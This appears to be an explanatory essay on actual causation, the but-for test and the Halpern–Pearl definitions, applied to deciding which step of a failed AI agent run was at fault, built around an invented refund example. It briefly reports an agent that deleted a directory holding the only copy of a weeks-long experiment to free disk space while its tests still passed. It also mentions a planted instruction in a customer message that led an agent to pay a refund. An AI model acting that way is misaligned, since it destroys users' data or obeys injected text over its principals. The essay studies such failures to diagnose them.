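# Actual causation and counterfactual tests for deciding which step of a process was at fault

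## What is being asked when one step of a failed process is called the one at fault?

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, such as this spark and this fire. Philosophers and lawyers have long looked for a test that identifies such causes. Engineers who run AI agents now need one too. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by itself, calling tools and reading the results, sometimes for hundreds of steps. When such a long task fails, the engineers have a complete record but still have to work out where it went wrong. Most of the proposed tests rely on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different.

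The following example is invented and will be used throughout. A shop lets an AI agent handle its refunds, and a customer returns an item 45 days after ordering it. The shop's current policy gives a full refund within 30 days of the order and half the price after that, so this customer should get half the price back. An older policy allowed full refunds for 60 days. The agent refunds the full price. The record of what the agent did, from the start of the task to the outcome, is its trajectory, or run, and each action or decision in it is a step.

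| Step | What the agent did | What it should have done |
|---|---|---|
| P | Read the old policy, with the 60-day limit | Read the current policy |
| M | Took the order to be 15 days old | Read the date correctly, as 45 days ago |
| K | Skipped the required check of the amount | Made the check, which would have caught the wrong amount |
| R | Issued the refund | The same |

Either misreading was enough to make the amount wrong, since the old policy pays in full at 45 days and the current one pays in full at 15. The outcome, a wrong refund going out, is F. Two people who ask which step was at fault could point to different rows of the table and both be right, because they may have different questions in mind:

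- Which steps made a difference to the outcome?
- Which steps were mistakes?
- Which steps was the agent to blame for, given what it knew?
- Which step should someone change to get a better result?

### Cause, mistake, blame and place of repair

If the agent had stopped before R, no wrong refund would have gone out. Issuing the refund was therefore a cause under the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. But R was not a mistake, because the shop owed the customer a refund and any correct run would have ended with one. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to refund the order and then pays out the money. Shah calls it a category error to blame the call that issued the money, since the call followed mechanically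 from the decision one step earlier. That seems right about blame, but the call is still a cause, because no money would have been paid without it.

A step can also be a mistake without causing the failure. Suppose the agent had mistyped a digit when it first looked up the order, got an error message and immediately entered the correct number. The typo would be a mistake, but it would not have contributed to the wrong refund. Negligence law makes the same distinction by requiring a claimant to show both that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the damage.

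Successful runs often contain mistakes. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs of agents that answer hard questions by searching for evidence. They divided each run into stretches with a single local aim and had experts mark the stretches that contained a harmful error. Of the runs that reached the right answer, 36.9% contained at least one such stretch. The experts did not mark mistakes from which the agent had recovered, so the share of successful runs with some mistake must be higher. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. They also found runs that failed without any single decisive mistake.

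Whether P was a mistake depends on the standard. By the standard of what the agent ought to have read, P was a mistake, because the agent read the wrong document. Rahman and colleagues use a narrower standard. They call a step an error only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at that point, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. In this sense, reading the old policy would not be an error if the shop's search tool had returned it with nothing to show its age, though relying on it could be an error if the page had been marked "superseded".

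That definition includes in "mistake" much of what other writers treat as blame. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, keep blame separate. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, one with live bullets and nine with blanks. None of them knows who has the live bullets. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. Only one marksman caused the death, but if each thought it equally likely that the live bullets were his, each has the same degree of blame, one tenth. A person's degree of blame is how much the outcome would have depended on their act, averaged over the situations they considered possible before acting. A doctor who gives a drug without knowing of its side effects may therefore cause a death and have no blame for it. A lawyer would reply that the doctor should have known, and would assess blame using the knowledge the doctor ought to have had. Chockler and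 Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the available alternatives, so a degree of blame is not yet a moral verdict. This is perhaps an advantage for software agents, since one can apply the definition without deciding whether they have intentions.

Where to make the repair is a separate question. For Shah, which step caused the failure is "the question that determines what to fix". Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) disagree in *DAAF*. Their example, which is close to step P, is an agent that keeps returning outdated policy information. The retrieval step may have run as designed, on stale text that some earlier rule selected. One could replace the text, change the rule that selects it or rewrite the agent's instructions, and each change would also affect other requests that use the same part. Yuan and colleagues trained a system to predict which change would help and tried it on 114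 customer-service tasks. The changes it chose fixed 52 of the 83 tasks that had failed and caused one of the 31 that had succeeded to fail.

Yuan and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point. The shop can know that P mattered without knowing which of those changes to make, and the best repair might be at a step where nobody did anything wrong. For example, the shop could make a change at R by altering the payment tool so that it refuses any refund without a completed check.

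Some institutions have rules that separate repair from blame. In a British order on accident inquiries, the provision *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents* makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation and forbids it to apportion blame or liability. Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, sets the same rule for air accident investigations, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains.

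Timing also matters to someone who wants to stop a bad run while it is still going, rather than repair the process afterwards. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each of 1,184 failed runs of coding agents: the error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign of trouble. Half of the runs had passed the first point by step 7, the second by about step 12 and the third by about step 16. In the refund run, the trouble starts with the misreadings, the money is gone at R, and the first sign may come weeks later, when someone checks the accounts.

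### One run and runs in general

"The drought caused the famine" is about one drought and one famine, so it is a claim of actual causation (also called token or singular causation). "Drowsy driving causes crashes" is about a kind of event, so it is a claim of general, or type, causation. Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022). Scientists are perhaps mostly after general claims, as Halpern (2015) remarks in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, while a court usually has to decide what caused a particular event.

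Even if the shop has excellent statistics showing that outdated policies lead to wrong refunds, they do not settle whether the outdated policy caused this one. In another run, the agent might read the old policy and still pay the right amount because the order is only ten days old. A finding about one run doesn't carry over to the next either, since the agent may misread a date once and never again. Insofar as "Which step was at fault?" is about causes, it is a question about actual causation. Someone planning repairs will usually also want to know what causes wrong refunds in general.

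### The run as a set of equations

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations. Each equation fixes the value of one variable from the values of others, and variables without an equation get their values from outside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The level of the gas depends on the knob, the flame depends on the gas and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the knob on high, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the meat comes out well done. To find out what would have happened if the flame had been low, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = low", leave every other equation alone and solve again. The meat is now rare. The gas is still on high, because the change affects only what depends on the flame. Replacing an equation in this way is called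 an intervention, and it gives the counterfactual "if the flame had been low, the meat would have been rare" a precise meaning.

For the refund run, let each variable be 1 if its event happened and 0 if it did not, so K = 1 means that the agent skipped the check. A variable W for "the amount is wrong" is also useful. The intervention sets K to 0, meaning that the agent did the check.

| Variable | Equation | In the actual run | With K set to 0 |
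|---|---|---|---|
| P | from outside | 1 | 1 |
| M | from outside | 1 | 1 |
| K | from outside | 1 | 0 |
| R | from outside | 1 | 1 |
| W | P or M | 1 | 1 |
| F | W and K and R | 1 | 0 |

Without W, the model reduces to F = (P or M) and K and R. If the check is done, the agent still misreads the policy and the date and arrives at the wrong amount. The check catches the error, a refund goes out for the right sum, and F is 0.

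This depends on assumptions built into the equations. One is that the check would have caught the wrong amount. Another is that the agent would then have issued a refund, when a real agent might have handed the case to a person or started again. We can stipulate these assumptions in an invented example, but for a real run they are claims about how the agent behaves and need to be tested. Shah uses equations of this kind for real runs and treats each action as a random draw by the language model from the actions it might have taken at that point. An intervention then gives a distribution of outcomes instead of a single one.

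The equations alone also don't determine the actual causes. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy and Billy are each holding a rock, and a window will break if either of them throws. Suzy throws and Billy does not. Billy's throw is still in the equation for the window because it could have made a difference, but it would be odd to say that his inaction broke the glass. Similarly, M would still be in the equation for F if the agent had read the date correctly. To decide what caused an outcome, one needs the equations, the values the variables actually took, and a rule for combining them. Rival accounts of actual causation disagree about that rule, most of all in cases like P and M, where each of two errors was enough on its own.

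### Why a label on the whole run is not enough

Often, people record only whether a run succeeded. This matters a lot in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded actions more likely. Several common methods apply the same final reward to every step. If the refund run were used for training, these methods would give the agent's correct order lookup the same low reward as its skipped check.

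Penalizing every step of a failed run can do considerable damage. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports on a small language model that learned to solve mathematics problems with tools. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a non-agent baseline. It kept calling tools about as often, but fewer of the calls ran successfully. The paper's explanation is that if failed runs contain more tool-call text per turn than successful ones, the penalties on tool calls outweigh the rewards, which can happen even when most runs succeed. Retries make this worse because a model tends to try again after a failed call. If the run then ends badly, the retry gets the same penalty as the original error, even if the retry worked. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) also points out the opposite problem, that useless steps in successful runs earn a reward. Wang and colleagues note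 that much of what a research agent does is exploration, such as trying out a possible answer and dropping it, which does no harm by itself. A penalty on a whole failed run falls on those steps too.

A "solved" label can mislead just as badly. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The project passed its tests and the run counts as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The run is clearly a failure if judged by the lost data but not if judged by the tests, so one has to specify the outcome before asking which step was at fault for it.

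In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to spread the label over the steps more sensibly by splitting the job in two. The model reviews its own finished run and lists each error, the step where it occurred and a passage that shows it, which a program then checks against the record. The penalty for each kind of error is calculated separately, from how strongly errors of that kind correlated with failure across many attempts at the same tasks. On long household tasks in a text-based simulation, a model trained this way succeeded 10.4 percentage points more often than one that started from the same point and learned without the diagnoses. On much shorter search tasks it did 2.7 points worse, so the diagnoses seem to help mainly when there are many steps to choose between. Because the penalties are based only on general correlations, applying one to a particular step assumes that the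 error had the effect in this run that errors of its kind tend to have.

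## What does correcting a single step show, and what does it leave open?

An obvious way to find out whether a step mattered is to ask what would have happened if the agent had got it right. Courts have long applied this but-for test to people's actions. Negligence claims normally have to meet it, and American courts also use it in discrimination cases. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about employers who had fired gay and transgender workers, the US Supreme Court described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", according to the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*.

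The two sides in *Bostock* disagreed about what to change in the counterfactual test. Suppose an employer fires a man for being attracted to men. If we change his sex and keep the attraction to men, we get a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. If we change his sex and keep him gay, we get a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The Court compared him with the woman attracted to men and found discrimination. The same difficulty arises with software agents, where "correct this step" can mean several things.

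### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a version of the but-for test that much of the later work on AI agents has adopted. They look at systems in which several agents take turns, so a mistake is a pair (i, t), meaning that agent i did something wrong at step t. For a trajectory τ, let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. To test a mistake, we replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave all earlier steps alone and adjust the later actions "accordingly to ensure correctness". If τ′ is the resulting trajectory, then

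Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise.

A mistake with Δ(i, t) = 1 is a decisive error. A run may contain several, which together form the set

C(τ) = {(i, t) : Δ(i, t) = 1}.

Zhang and colleagues take the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t as the principal cause of the failure. The refund run has only one agent, so we only need to identify t.

### Four things to settle before running the test

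The test has no definite answer until someone has settled four things:

- which outcome counts as the failure,
- what the agent does instead at the corrected step,
- which parts of the run stay as they were,
- which parts run again, and who or what decides how they go.

The choice of outcome matters most clearly for R. Stopping the agent there would have prevented the wrong refund, but the customer would have received nothing, so it would not have helped if the failure is that the customer did not get half the price back. The chosen outcome can also be much closer to the step. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that adjusts which information a long-running agent keeps in view. The system changes that information at one point in a run and compares only the agent's decision at that point, because a full rerun may go differently for unrelated reasons. This makes it easier to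 isolate the effect of the change, but a better decision at one step may still not make the run succeed.

Researchers also differ on what should replace the step. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, assume an oracle that knows the ideal action at every step. *ReCast* (2026) requires a feasible corrective action. Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, require only that some replacement would lead to success and that it be about as large as the original step. Without the size limit, the agent at P could read the current policy and also note that the order is 45 days old. That would correct M as well, so we could no longer learn much about P from a success. Shah has the same model choose again at that step, without specifying a correct action.

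All of these definitions leave the steps before the correction unchanged, but they differ on what happens after it. The refund run shows how much this difference matters. Suppose we correct P, so that the agent reads the current policy.

With the later record fixed, the agent still takes the order to be 15 days old, so it still arrives at a full refund and skips the check. The equation gives F = (0 or 1) and 1 and 1 = 1. The run still fails, so P was not a but-for cause.

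**The later steps become correct.** Zhang and colleagues require this. The agent reads the date properly, makes the check and refunds half the price. The run succeeds, so P was a decisive error.

**The same agent continues.** Suppose this agent misreads the date 70% of the time and, independently, skips the check 90% of the time. Once P is corrected and the agent has the current policy, it sends a wrong refund only if it makes both mistakes, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The run will probably still fail, but correcting P lowers the probability of a wrong refund from 0.90 to 0.63. With the old policy, the amount is wrong however the agent reads the date, so it sends a wrong refund whenever it skips the check.

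The same calculation for the other two mistakes gives the following results.

| Step corrected | Later record stays fixed | Later steps become correct | Same agent continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (old policy) | Wrong refund | Right refund | Wrong refund with probability 0.63 |
| M (misread date) | Wrong refund | Right refund | Wrong refund with probability 0.90 |
| K (skipped check) | Right refund | Right refund | Right refund |

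The earliest mistake whose correction saves the run is K if we keep the later steps as recorded, and P if we make them correct. If we let the same agent continue after the correction, the answer depends on how likely success has to be before we count the run as saved. P qualifies at a threshold of one in three but not at one in two.

Different papers use different versions. In Xia and colleagues' version and in *ReCast*, the system continues from the corrected action. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) let the rest of the run "unfold correctly", which is close to the 2025 wording. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) present their definition as the established one but have the rest "unfold accordingly", which could mean either. On a run like the refund run, these are different tests, and we can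 learn little about one from a score on the other.

Each version is a reasonable way to answer a different question. Holding the later record fixed shows whether the outcome depended on P, given everything else the agent did. The edited record may not make sense, however, since an agent that has just read about a 30-day limit might go on to cite a 60-day one. Making the later steps correct shows whether the task could still have succeeded at P. Letting the agent continue shows roughly how much correcting P would have helped in practice, but a single rerun gives only one of the possible outcomes. Xia and colleagues object that conclusions from replays can be unstable, because changing one step also changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents. Their own definition includes a rerun, but their system uses a language model to read the record and estimate what the rerun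 would have shown.

### How the test turns into "find the first mistake"

Under the 2025 definition, the earliest decisive error in a failed run is always the agent's first mistake, unless the task had already become impossible by then, for example because the shop's policy page was offline. If the task was still solvable, replacing the first mistake with a correct action and making every later action correct produces a run with no mistakes, which succeeds. The first mistake is therefore a decisive error, and it is the earliest one because no mistake came before it.

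Later mistakes also qualify, because any mistake counts as decisive if the agent could still have saved the task at that point. This is why all three rows of the table show a right refund in the middle column. The counterfactual part of the definition therefore rules out very few mistakes, and the choice among the rest depends almost entirely on the rule about the earliest step.

This can lead to a plainly wrong answer. Suppose the refund run had begun with the typo in the order number, which the agent corrected at once. If we correct the typo and make every later step correct, the customer gets the right refund. The typo then counts as the earliest decisive error, although the agent had recovered from it before opening the policy.

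Harmless mistakes of this kind are common. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs and found 381, about 7.6 per run. Excluding the one critical error in each run, 331 remained. The agents later repaired 205 of these (61.9%), and another 22 (6.6%) went unrepaired but had no effect. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number. The other 104 persisted to the end. Wherever one of the harmless errors came first, it would count as the step at fault under a literal reading of the definition.

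In practice, people don't apply the definition so literally. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to choose the agent with the most serious mistake if several made mistakes, and to pick an agent even if none made an obvious one. The language models that try to reproduce these labels get different instructions. Under one set, the model names the agent directly responsible and where that agent first went wrong. Under another, it names the most critical mistake, and under a third, it goes through the run and stops at the first step with an error that could hinder the task. An annotator who follows the guideline might well choose K in the refund run, while a model that stops at the first error would choose P.

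Letting the same agent continue does not fully solve the problem because, as Shah points out, a model that chooses again at an early step also chooses again at every later one. An irrelevant early step can then seem to matter because the rerun gives the agent another chance at the later step that did matter. If we redraw the order lookup in the refund run, for instance, the agent may happen to open the current policy this time and go on to make the check. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still has a clear effect. Zhu, Lai and colleagues instead define the root cause as the earliest step for which some replacement leads to success. Taken literally, this definition could make almost any early step the root cause, given enough luck in the steps that follow.

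The search procedure is narrower than the formula. It takes a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, traces back from the end of the successful one to a step that both share, and tests repairs on the steps that follow that shared step in the failed attempt. It goes back further only if none of the repairs works. This keeps the search near places where the two attempts differ, but because it stops at the first repair that works, it may return a later step than the formula would.

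### When every link in a chain passes

The but-for test has another problem, even if all the mistakes did harm. It counts every necessary condition as a cause, and an outcome usually has many. Justice Deane of the High Court of Australia gave the example of a decapitation, for which having a head is a necessary condition but hardly a cause. Restricting the test to mistakes excludes such conditions, but it does not help when one mistake leads to another.

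*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an agent that works on telecommunications networks. At step 5 the agent decides not to look at the configuration and assumes that a parameter is 40. It continues its calculation with 40 at step 12 and presents the result at step 20. The user then objects that the configuration sets the parameter to 42. Correcting any one of these steps would have given the user the right answer, so all three pass the test. Yet most people would say that the agent made the error at step 5 and only repeated it in the later steps.

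The but-for test does not show where wrong content came from, so it cannot separate the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on. Jiang and colleagues have a language model give each step a role, such as origin, propagation, manifestation or recovered error. Another role covers a necessary action that the agent never took. The model also scores how far a step introduced the error (a) and how far it inherited the error (h), both between 0 and 1. The step's strength as an origin is a × (1 − h), where h also accounts for errors passed on from earlier steps. A step that only repeats the number 40 has a high h, so its strength as an origin is close to zero, even if the result depended heavily on that step.

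Liao and colleagues use a simpler rule, which treats a later wrong step as a carrier of an earlier error unless it introduces a new error, substantially transforms the earlier one or makes a consequential decision about how the run proceeds. They look for the earliest deviation that affected later steps and was never repaired. They also have rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a bad plan or the one that carried it out. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) also favors the earliest step when an error spreads through data, but it can hold a planner responsible for repeating a plan after multiple signs that something is wrong.

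These rules work well for the parameter of 40 but are less decisive in the refund run. R carries the wrong amount to the customer, so it is a carrier of earlier errors. K is a new error under Liao's rule, because reading the wrong policy did not cause the agent to skip the check. P and M are also origins. Sorting steps into origins and carriers therefore still leaves three candidates.

Neither Jiang's nor Liao's method reruns the agent. Jiang and colleagues delete steps from a graph of how the error spread and calculate how much of the spread this would block, while Liao and colleagues ask a model whether a minimal repair would have saved the run. These estimates take little compute and may often be right, but they are somewhat circular because they rely on the same reading of the record that produced the candidate steps. If a model decides that step 5 is the origin and then judges that a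 repair at step 5 would be the best one, the second judgment is not independent evidence for the first.

### Should the earliest step get the blame?

One reason to name the earliest decisive step is that two people who agree on which errors were decisive will then also agree on the answer. *ReCast* uses the rule for this reason, to get a unique target for each failed run. Another reason is that in a simple chain the earliest error is the origin, so correcting it also removes the later errors that carry it forward. Zhu, Lai and colleagues justify the rule this way. If several steps could have been repaired, they treat the later ones as consequences of the first.

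But a later mistake need not be a consequence of an earlier one. K would have been a mistake even if the agent had read the right policy, and it is the only one of the three whose correction would have saved the run with everything else left as it was. If we blame P because it came first, we miss this. The order can also be arbitrary. If the agent had looked at the date before it looked up the policy, M would have been the earliest error and we would have blamed it instead, though neither error would have been any better or worse.

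Several recent methods therefore add conditions. *ToolAnchor* (2026), which looks for steps where a different decision might have improved the result, warns a model against the "First Mistake" trap of choosing the earliest error even if the agent recovered from it or it made no difference. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a model check, for each candidate step, whether a later step fixed the error and whether an unbroken causal path leads from the candidate to the failure. The typo in the order number would fail both checks. However, the model may afterwards change its answer only to an earlier step, so it cannot correct a first answer that was too early.

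Qi and colleagues go furthest. They keep an error as a candidate if it remained active and affected the final result, or if the agent fixed it only after using more than half of the run. But they don't automatically blame the earliest candidate. An agent may waste a lot of time on one error, recover, and later break an instruction for unrelated reasons. The first error is to blame only if the time it wasted plausibly kept the agent from avoiding the later one. This seems right, but it again requires a judgment that the earliest-step rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

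Courts faced a similar choice in *March v Stramare*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1991. A driver had parked a truck along the centre line of a six-lane road in Adelaide late one night, with its hazard lights on, to unload fruit and vegetables. March, who was drunk and speeding, ran into it and sued. The accident would not have happened without the truck, and it presumably would not have happened if March had been sober. The trial judge assigned 30% of the responsibility to the truck driver's side and 70% to March. An appeal court then assigned all of it to March, the last to act. The High Court restored the trial judge's division.

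Most of the judges also held that the but-for test could not be the only test of causation in negligence, and that common sense and policy mattered too. Justice McHugh disagreed. He wanted to keep but-for as the sole test of causation and use policy only to decide how far a wrongdoer's liability should extend. The law has since moved some way towards his view. The Australian judge James Edelman suggested in the Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility* that the common-sense test may be in decline. As Carter Newell's *The 'but for' test of causation in Australian law* explains, Australian statutes now have courts decide separately whether a breach of duty was a factual cause and whether liability should extend to the harm, and the but-for test is again the main tool for the factual question.

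Researchers who study agents could separate the two questions in the same way. They could first list every mistake whose correction would have changed the outcome, stating their assumptions about the later steps. They could then choose from the list by a rule that suits their purpose, such as picking the earliest mistake, the most serious one or the one where the error originated. At present, a single label such as "decisive error" often covers both the finding and the choice, so readers cannot tell whether two methods disagree about what happened or only about how to apply the label.

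### When the test finds too few causes

A rule for choosing from the list can't help if the but-for test leaves a cause off it, which happens in two kinds of case. In overdetermination, two events occur and each is enough for the outcome. If either P or M is corrected alone and the rest of the record is held fixed, the other misreading still makes the amount wrong. Neither is therefore a but-for cause, although the amount would have been right without both. In preemption, one event causes the outcome and so prevents a backup from causing it. Suppose a scheduled job would have sent the same wrong refund that night if the agent had not sent it first. The refund would have gone out with or without R, so R fails the test even though R sent the money.

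## What do the Halpern–Pearl definitions add to the but-for test?

In the standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Almost everyone would still say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

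Software has many backups that work like Billy's rock, such as default values and templates. Suppose the shop's agent has to fill in a form before it pays a refund. The customer should get half the price back, but the agent enters the full price. If it had left the amount blank, a template would have filled in the full price. The amount would have been wrong either way, but the agent is the one that entered it.

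In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation to cover such cases. Their definition applies the but-for test under a contingency, which fixes the values of some of the other variables during the test. They revised the definition in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. The versions differ in which contingencies they allow.

### The three clauses

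A verdict always refers to a structural causal model and to the values that its outside variables had on the occasion. Let φ be the outcome and X = x the candidate, where X can be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it satisfies three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
- AC2: φ depends on X under a permitted contingency.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

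Because of AC1, a misread date cannot be a cause in a run where the agent read the date correctly. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, Halpern notes, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. When a cause consists of several events, each one is called part of a cause. The three versions of the definition differ only in AC2.

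### How AC2 changed

Let C be the variables that the contingency fixes and N all the others, including X. (The original papers call these W and Z.) The expression [X ← x′] φ means that φ would happen if we set X to x′. The sign ¬ means "not", and an asterisk marks a variable's actual value.

The 2001 version of AC2 has two parts:

AC2(a): [X ← x′, C ← c] ¬φ, for some x′, C and c.

AC2(b): [X ← x, C ← c, N′ ← n*] φ, for every subset N′ of N.

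Part (a) is the but-for test under a contingency. The values c can differ from the variables' actual values, so we may suppose that Billy does not throw. Whether the bottle breaks then depends on whether Suzy throws. But we could equally suppose that Suzy does not throw, and then it depends on whether Billy does.

Part (b) excludes Billy's throw as a cause. It requires that X be enough for the outcome under the contingency, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, so if we hold that fixed and Suzy does not throw, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws. His throw therefore fails part (b), while Suzy's passes.

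Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 definition in 2003. A prisoner dies if one man loads a gun and a second man fires it, or if a third man loads and fires his own gun. The first man loads, the second does not fire, and the third shoots the prisoner. Intuitively, the first man's loading did not cause the death, because the gun he loaded was never fired. The 2001 definition still counts it as a cause, because it allows us to test the contingency in which the second man fires and the third does not. In that contingency, the prisoner dies if the first man loads the gun and lives if he does not. The same problem would arise if an agent drafted a wrong refund, never submitted the draft, and then paid the wrong amount by another route.

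The 2005 version strengthens part (b):

AC2(b), updated: [X ← x, C′ ← c, N′ ← n*] φ, for every subset C′ of C and every subset N′ of N.

The candidate cause now has to be enough for the outcome even when we impose only part of the contingency. If we stop the third man from shooting but leave the second man alone, the second man does not fire and the prisoner lives. The first gun is still loaded in this case, so loading it no longer counts as a cause. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) add in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that this change also gave more intuitive results in program verification, where engineers look for the part of a program that made it violate its specification.

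In one of the later counterexamples, a lamp has three switches, each with the positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights up when at least two switches are in the same position. The switches are at 1, −1 and −1. The first switch counts as a cause of the light under both the 2001 and the 2005 definitions, even though it seems to have nothing to do with it. This is because, if we move one of the other switches to 1, the lamp is on when the first switch is at 1 and off when it is at 0.

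An even stranger result comes from an election in which candidate A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. Under both definitions, the two people who voted for B are causes of A's victory. This is because the count would have been 9–2–8 if eight of A's supporters had voted for C. If one of B's voters had then also switched to C, the result would have been a 9–1–9 tie. If C is not on the ballot, the two votes for B are not causes. Some AI systems generate many answers to a question and choose the most common one. The outvoted answers could likewise count as causes of the winning one.

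One can deal with many of these cases by adding variables to the model or by excluding abnormal contingencies, but Halpern did not always find these repairs satisfactory. In 2015 he restricted the contingencies instead:

AC2, modified: [X ← x′, C ← c*] ¬φ, for some x′ and C.

The contingency may now only freeze variables at their actual values, so we can no longer suppose that a man fired when he did not or that eight people voted differently. As a result, the loaded gun, the odd switch and the two losing votes all stop being causes. The definition also doesn't need a part (b), because when X and the frozen variables all have their actual values, nothing has changed and the outcome still happens.

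Halpern justifies the restriction by noting that when we argue that Suzy and not Billy broke the bottle, we point to what actually happened, namely that her rock hit it and his did not. The restriction also helps anyone who studies recorded runs, because the values to freeze are already in the record, whereas the older versions may require inventing steps that the agent never took.

### Suzy, Billy and the template

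To apply the modified definition to the bottle, we need variables for the throws (ST and BT), for the rocks hitting the bottle (SH and BH) and for the bottle shattering (BS). Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit first. The table shows what happens if Suzy does not throw, depending on which variables we freeze.

| Variable | Equation | Actual | ST = 0, nothing frozen | ST = 0, SH and BH frozen | ST = 0, only BH frozen |
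|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST | from outside | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT | from outside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SH | ST | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| BH | BT and not SH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BS | SH or BH | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If Suzy had not thrown and we hold nothing else fixed, Billy's rock hits the bottle. If we hold fixed both Suzy's hit and Billy's miss, her rock hits the bottle even though she never threw it. The bottle survives only if we hold Billy's miss fixed and let Suzy's hit change, and this makes her throw an actual cause.

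We would fail to identify Suzy's throw as a cause if we froze everything that happened after it, or if we let all of it change in response. The modified definition lets us choose which later variables to freeze at their actual values. Her throw counts as a cause if, under at least one such choice, the outcome would not occur without it.

Billy's throw is not a cause. If he does not throw, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot change that. The two throws together pass AC2, since the bottle stays whole if neither of them throws, but they fail AC3 because Suzy's throw passes AC2 alone. The full list of causes contains Suzy's throw and her rock hitting the bottle.

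The template case works in the same way. Let A be 1 if the agent writes the full price and 0 if it leaves the field blank. Let T be 1 if the template contains the full price, D be 1 if the template fills in the field, and W be 1 if the amount is wrong. Then

D = T and not A,

W = A or D.

In the actual run, A = 1, T = 1, D = 0 and W = 1. If we set A to 0 and let D change, D becomes 1 and the amount is still wrong. If we also freeze D at its actual value of 0, the field stays blank and W is 0. The agent's step is therefore an actual cause of the wrong amount. The template is not, because the agent's figure is on the form whatever the template contains. The shop may still want to fix the template, which would cause the error the next time an agent leaves the field blank.

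A backup can also be a reason for refusal that was never applied. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit and the bank turns her down. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her for that. If her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her for her gender. So neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause. But if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan. Holding facts fixed doesn't produce the same result for her credit, so of the two, only her gender caused the rejection. This seems right, since the bank never looked at her credit.

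These contingencies are odd. Alice becomes a man with bad credit who does not fail the check, which the bank's rules make impossible. Billy throws perfectly at an intact bottle and still does not hit it. I think the best defence is that freezing isolates the path by which the outcome actually came about, rather than predicting what would have happened. But this means that a verdict of actual causation, unlike a but-for verdict, gives no assurance that leaving out the step would have helped, and in the template case it would not have.

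### The definitions only add causes

Halpern proves that any single event that is a but-for cause is also a cause under all three versions. He also proves that any event that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause by itself under the other two. The proof moves the other events in the joint cause, at their changed values, into the contingency, which the 2001 and 2005 versions allow. The outcome then depends on the remaining event, because AC3 guarantees that changing only the others would not have been enough. The converse is false, as the lamp and the election show, so the modified version is the strictest of the three.

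In the refund run, the skipped check K and the payment R are but-for causes of the wrong refund, and they remain causes under every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The versions differ only on whether P and M are causes.

This also means none of the definitions can shorten a list of but-for causes that was already too long. In the telecommunications run with the wrong parameter, for example, all three steps that passed the but-for test are also actual causes.

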